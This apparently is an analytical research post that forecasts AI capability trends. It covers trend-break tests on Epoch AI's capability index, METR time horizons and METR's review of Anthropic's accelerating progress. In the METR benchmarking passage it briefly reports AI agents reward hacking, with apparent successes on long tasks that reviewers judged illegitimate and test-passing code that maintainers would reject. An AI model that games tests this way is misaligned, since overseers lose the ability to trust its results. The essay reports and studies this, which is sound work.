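All these forecasts take the path of compute as given, but a large algorithmic advance could change that path by making compute more valuable. After DeepSeek released its efficient V3 and R1 models, Epoch AI argued that AI companies would need more chips, though many commentators predicted they would need fewer. Epoch AI reasoned that a better algorithm makes a large training run more rewarding, because the resulting model will be more capable. It also makes AI services cheaper and better, so customers may use more of them in place of other things they pay for, including human work.

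How strongly an algorithmic advance encourages companies to build larger models depends on the kind of advance. Distillation mainly helps other developers catch up, so it gives the leading companies little reason to build larger models. Several of DeepSeek's architecture changes should help at any scale. An advance that makes the capability curve steeper gives the strongest incentive. An advance that lifts the curve without making it steeper would lead companies to spend more only if the higher capability earned them disproportionately more money.

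Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were becoming much more efficient. Greater efficiency therefore doesn't always reduce spending, but this doesn't show that it caused the increase. Such growth can also end, as it did for ordinary computing. Computers' share of the US economy rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 percent in 2000 as they became cheaper, and then fell. Epoch AI suggests this was because most people who wanted a computer or a phone had one by then. It expects AI to avoid a similar decline if it can do a large part of human work, because businesses would then pay for compute with money they now spend on wages.

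The model of Cunningham and colleagues also includes this loop. They report that AI laboratories' revenue has grown about threefold a year. If the 14-point yearly rise in the ECI caused all of that growth, each point would add about 8 percent to revenue. If a company's spending on training compute rose in proportion to its revenue, each gain in capability would lead to a further gain about half as large (0.08 × 6.5 ≈ 0.5), which is too small for the loop to sustain itself.

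However, acceleration depends on the sum of the two loops' contributions. At 9 percent per point, the research loop contributes almost 0.6, bringing the total to about 1.1, just over the threshold. Both figures are generous, since the productivity gain is probably an overestimate and some revenue growth comes from more people discovering existing products. With a twofold productivity gain, the total is about 0.8, below the threshold. Laboratories also pay for much of their compute with investors' money, so their budgets depend on investors' expectations as well as revenue.

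The spending loop is slower than the research loop because a company can use a new algorithm within weeks, while new chips and power plants take years to build. If compute growth slowed because investors doubted the returns, an impressive advance could revive it fairly soon, using chips and factories that already exist. If the limit were the number of chip factories, extra money would at first mostly raise chip prices.

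## How to tell whether a capability curve has bent upward

An advance that restored rapid progress would show up as a trend break, a lasting change in the slope of a capability series. In the earlier example of a slowdown, capability advances at about 56 percent of its old speed, which would cut the ECI's growth from 14 points a year to about 8. The index's growth rate rose by roughly that much in 2024, so that episode is the best guide to how soon forecasters could recognise a recovery and how well they could explain it.

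### Fitting one line or two

Let S be the highest ECI score so far and t the date. Steady progress gives a straight line, S = a + bt. To allow for a bend at some date τ, a forecaster adds one more term:

$$S = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\;t-\tau)$$

The slope is b before τ and b + c after it. The two lines have to meet at τ, so this formula can describe a bend but not a jump.

Epoch AI fitted both versions to the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for τ and kept 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared error. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, which Epoch AI describes as an acceleration of about 90 percent.

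Two joined lines always fit the data at least as well as one, and searching 5,000 dates for a bend makes it more likely that one will appear by chance. Epoch AI therefore compared the fits using AIC and BIC, two standard scores where lower is better and each extra constant adds a penalty.

| | One line | Two joined lines |
|---|---|---|
| Constants fitted | 2 | 4 |
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 |

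The AIC values imply that adding the bend reduced the squared error by about 42 percent. If a forecaster had named the date in advance, the probability of so large an improvement by chance would be about 0.7 percent under a standard F-test. Counting the date as another fitted constant raises that to about 3 percent. Both figures assume independent errors, which is doubtful for a series of records. A stricter test would simulate many straight-line series with the same scatter, search each for its best break, and count how often the improvement is at least as large.

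Epoch AI also resampled its data 2,000 times and refitted the lines. Two lines fit better than one in about 90 percent of the resamples by AIC and 80 percent by BIC. The result therefore doesn't depend on one or two models, but the resampling doesn't measure the rate of false alarms. In a similar exercise, the 90 percent interval was 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. The evidence for some acceleration is fairly good, but the size and timing of the acceleration are uncertain.

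The same method applied to METR's time horizons gave a smaller acceleration, 40 percent from October 2024.

### What forecasters could have known about o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and the full o1 in December. The ECI did not yet exist, but its later scores show what a forecaster with such an index could have concluded at each date. The last two columns of the table assume the old slope of 8.3 points a year, the first starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the second from o1.

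| Model | Date | Score (interval) | Old slope from June 2024 | Old slope from o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 130.0 | |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.2 (129.7–139.7) | 131.9 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) | 134.1 | 142.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) | 136.8 | 145.0 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 148.8 (146.9–153.7) | 138.1 | 146.3 |
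| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 (151.5–158.4) | 141.8 | 149.9 |

Epoch AI's break test uses these scores. In a later edition of the index, the records for September and December 2024 are 135.9 and 142.7.

In September, the forecaster could not have ruled out the old trend, because the predicted score of 131.9 was well inside o1-preview's interval. The step was also smaller than it appears in the table, since this edition gives Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 132.3 points in May. Unlike a single score, OpenAI's own charts gave a reason to expect further gains, because they showed o1's mathematics scores rising with both reinforcement learning and longer thinking.

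By December, o1 was eight points above the old trend, or about a year ahead of it, a gap too large to blame on measurement error. But the forecaster still could not tell whether progress had sped up or had jumped once. Three months separated o1-preview from o1, and the slope between their two scores would have been 27 points a year, far above any rate that followed.

Later models gradually ruled out a single jump followed by the old slope. In April 2025, o3 was still consistent with that explanation. In June, o3-pro scored slightly too high, though uncertainty in o1's score could have explained the difference. Only Gemini 3 Pro scored clearly too high. Even a line with the old slope that starts at the top of o1's interval reaches 151.4 by November 2025, slightly below the bottom of Gemini 3 Pro's interval.

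#### Why the fitted break came before o1-preview

The fitted break comes five months before o1-preview, which seems odd if reasoning models caused it. One likely reason is that the formula cannot represent a jump. If capability jumps by J points and then grows c points a year faster than before, two fitted lines that have to meet will do so about J/c years before the jump. With a slope change of 7.1 points a year, a jump of only 3 points would make the fitted break five months too early.

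A lull after GPT-4 may also have contributed to the fitted break. The record rose by less than 1.5 points in the 13 months before the break, which made the earlier slope look flatter. The date of a fitted break is therefore weak evidence about its cause.

#### Separating a jump from a new slope

The remedy is to let the lines differ in height as well as slope. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), one of eight candidate curves used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The others included a single line, two joined lines, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

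Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted results that were not used to fit it. It fitted the curves to results up to a certain date, measured their errors over the following six months, then added the next result and repeated the process. This guards against choosing a flexible curve that fits past results closely but predicts later ones badly.

Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The line for reasoning models showed a one-off jump and was roughly two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so the data are not enough to determine the current growth rate precisely.

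A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, giving them five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of task, which may explain the result. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest break reliably.

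### How long a new slope takes to show

If progress sped up from 8 to 15 points a year, the record after six months would be only 3.5 points higher than without the speedup. Gemini 3 Pro's interval extends 2.5 points below its score and 4.4 points above it, so the measurement error on a single model could hide the whole change or produce a false one of the same size.

Additional models make the estimated slope more precise, mainly because they cover a longer period. The table assumes a new record every three months and a standard error of 2 points on each score. It uses the textbook formula for the error of a fitted slope, σ/√Σ(t − t̄)², and includes only models released since the break.

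| Time since the break | Extra points gained | 95% margin on the new slope, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.5 | ±11 |
| 12 months | 7 | ±5 |
| 18 months | 10.5 | ±3 |
| 24 months | 14 | ±2 |

After six months, a true slope of 15 could easily look like 5 or 25. Telling a slope of 15 from a slope of 8 takes at least about a year. Earlier data would shorten the wait somewhat by fixing the starting height, but uncertainty about the date of the break would lengthen it.

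Waiting has a downside, though. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* compares two readings of METR's data, a doubling every seven months since 2019 and every four months since 2024. AI could complete month-long software tasks by the end of 2027 at the faster rate and by the end of 2029 at the slower one. METR's original report mentioned a possible doubling time of three to five months, based on only six data points. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the organisation's 2026 update gave much faster growth than the seven-month estimate, so the early suspicion was roughly right.

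A forecaster can assign a probability to each explanation instead of choosing one. Epoch AI's BIC values imply that the data are 5.7 times as likely with a break as without one. Someone who had given a break a 20 percent chance beforehand would raise that to about 59 percent.

#### The revised index

On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI announced that it was moving the ECI to a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The break estimates above use the older scores. The lines would have to be refitted to the new scores to show whether the revision strengthens or weakens the evidence for the 2024 acceleration.

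The new method should help break tests account for uncertainty in the scores. A forecaster can draw one plausible score for every model from the Bayesian estimates, work out which models would have set records, fit the two lines, and repeat this thousands of times. The resulting range of slopes would reflect both the measurement error in every score and the uncertainty about which models held the record. If that range became much wider, the case for a break would be weaker even if the best-fitting date stayed the same.

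### Finding out what caused the change

#### Training compute

The first step is to subtract what faster compute growth can explain. If an e-fold (2.7-fold) increase in training compute C adds k points to the ECI, the remaining slope is

$$\frac{dS}{dt} - k\,\frac{d\ln C}{dt}$$

With the k of about 6.5 used by Cunningham and colleagues, compute could explain the extra 7.1 points a year in 2024 only if its yearly growth factor had roughly tripled, for example from 1.6 to 4.8. But training compute for most state-of-the-art models grew slowly in the two and a half years after GPT-4. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) similarly observed in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the gains from reasoning models had come largely without larger training runs.

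The value of k is rough. Taken literally, it implies that fivefold yearly growth in compute adds 10.5 points a year, more than the index gained from all causes before the break. The calculation also leaves out experimental compute, which was growing fast. The result makes it unlikely that larger final training runs caused the 2024 break, but it does not show that better algorithms would have arrived without more compute for experiments.

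#### Inference and training for the test

Longer thinking can raise scores without any improvement in the model, so a forecaster should compare models at equal inference compute. ECI entries often use different reasoning settings. For instance, GPT-5.1 scored 150.3 at "high" and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 at the higher "xhigh", so some of the rise could come from the change in setting.

Developers can also improve scores by training for the kinds of task in a benchmark. The three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's comparison mostly cover programming and mathematics, the main subjects of reinforcement learning. METR found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent AI agents' solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that led the ECI, on tasks from its own work, and none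 met the standard it expects of employees. Both results describe performance at a single time, so they don't rule out rapid improvement in real work. But they show that a higher benchmark score can exaggerate how useful a model has become.

#### The test itself

A new set of tasks or a new test harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, can also raise scores. METR's 2026 update added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and its estimate of the recent rate of progress rose sharply. The new tasks may measure capable models better, but the before-and-after comparison is fair only if METR also tests the older models on them. The simplest way to check whether the new conditions raised the scores is to run a few old models again under them.

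Results also become unreliable when models outgrow a task set. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, can complete 12-hour tasks half the time. That task length is about twice the estimate for the previous leader, released two months earlier. According to Understanding AI, this score did much to make progress look like it was accelerating. But Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports an interval of 5 to 61 hours for the public frontier at that time, a range of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. METR's reviewers also judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate because of reward hacking.

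### METR's review inside Anthropic

Outsiders usually have to rely on public scores to explain a break in a capability curve. But when METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic provided internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and METR interviewed about 15 of the company's staff.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the conclusions METR published on 5 November. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, measured on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

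METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called this figure very uncertain. If it is right, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before even without that help. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted human researchers and rarely contributed independently.

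METR found that progress could accelerate without training compute growing faster than before. But training compute was still growing, as was Anthropic's spending on compute, so the review gives no direct evidence of how fast Anthropic would improve if that growth stopped.

#### Weaknesses in the evidence

The strongest evidence that the curve has bent upward comes from models that outsiders cannot test. Mowshowitz says someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. The technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had reported a speed-up of 1.7. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR arrived at 1.9 by adding unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026.

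Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. People within METR also disagreed, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

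Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent change look larger. Epoch AI's scores offer some support for this. Anthropic held the ECI record with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, but from then until September 2025 its best score rose by about 12.5 points a year, while the overall record rose by about 14.8. Part of the later acceleration could be one company catching up. The index also favours tasks with checkable answers, though METR noted that it may sometimes understate growth in real-world effects.

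Reports from Anthropic's employees add little evidence. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual speed is not the same as company speed. Kwa (2026) tried to infer research productivity from Anthropic's report that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic assumptions, he estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled individual researchers' output. His estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with the estimate.

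#### Whether progress keeps accelerating

The technology writer Ramez Naam raised a different objection in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September 2026, before METR published its review. He argued that the level had risen but the rate had not kept climbing. A one-off increase in speed bends the curve once, while a self-reinforcing process would keep bending it upward.

The public record fits Naam's view fairly well. The ECI has shown no second bend of similar size since 2024, and Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that AI contributed less to research than progress would need to sustain its own acceleration.

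METR's result is evidence that one company sped up again, but an average over a single year cannot show whether the pace was still rising at the end of it. Comparing the two halves of that year would not help much, given the ±11-point margin on a six-month slope. Mowshowitz is more alarmed and says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people, less than a year away. That extrapolation depends on the acceleration continuing, which the data cannot yet confirm.

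Naam's objection counts against forecasts of an intelligence explosion more than against forecasts of a recovery from a compute slowdown, because a single lasting increase from 8 to 14 points a year would restore the old pace.

### Early signs and their false alarms

This list ranks possible signs that better algorithms have restored rapid progress, with the most informative first.

1. A developer's new methods beat its old ones at the same training compute, and the gain holds at every step of a scaling ladder. This could appear before any capability index moves. A poorly tuned baseline is the usual false alarm.

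2. Record models from several companies stay above the old trend for at least a year. After only a few months, the cause may be a single jump or a revision of the index.

3. Progress also speeds up on unfamiliar tests such as WeirdML V2, and on real work. These series are short, so two or three good models in a row can look like a break.

4. Models complete longer tasks while their cost stays the same share of what a person would charge. Cheaper chips or subsidised prices can produce the same pattern without better algorithms.

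5. Independent reviewers with access to internal data report faster progress at fixed or slowly growing compute. One company may only be catching up, and redactions can prevent others from checking.

6. METR's time horizon rises well above its trend. With few very long tasks in the test set, a handful of lucky or illegitimate successes can have the same effect.

7. Researchers make discoveries faster in fields with good public records. METR has examined such records for cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, as well as a public contest to train a small language model quickly. A surge of interest or spending can also raise the number of discoveries.

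8. AI companies' revenue growth increases. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives combined growth of 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic's share increased, even if neither company did.

9. Employees say they are much more productive, or merge far more code. They may be producing longer code or speeding up work that was never holding research back.
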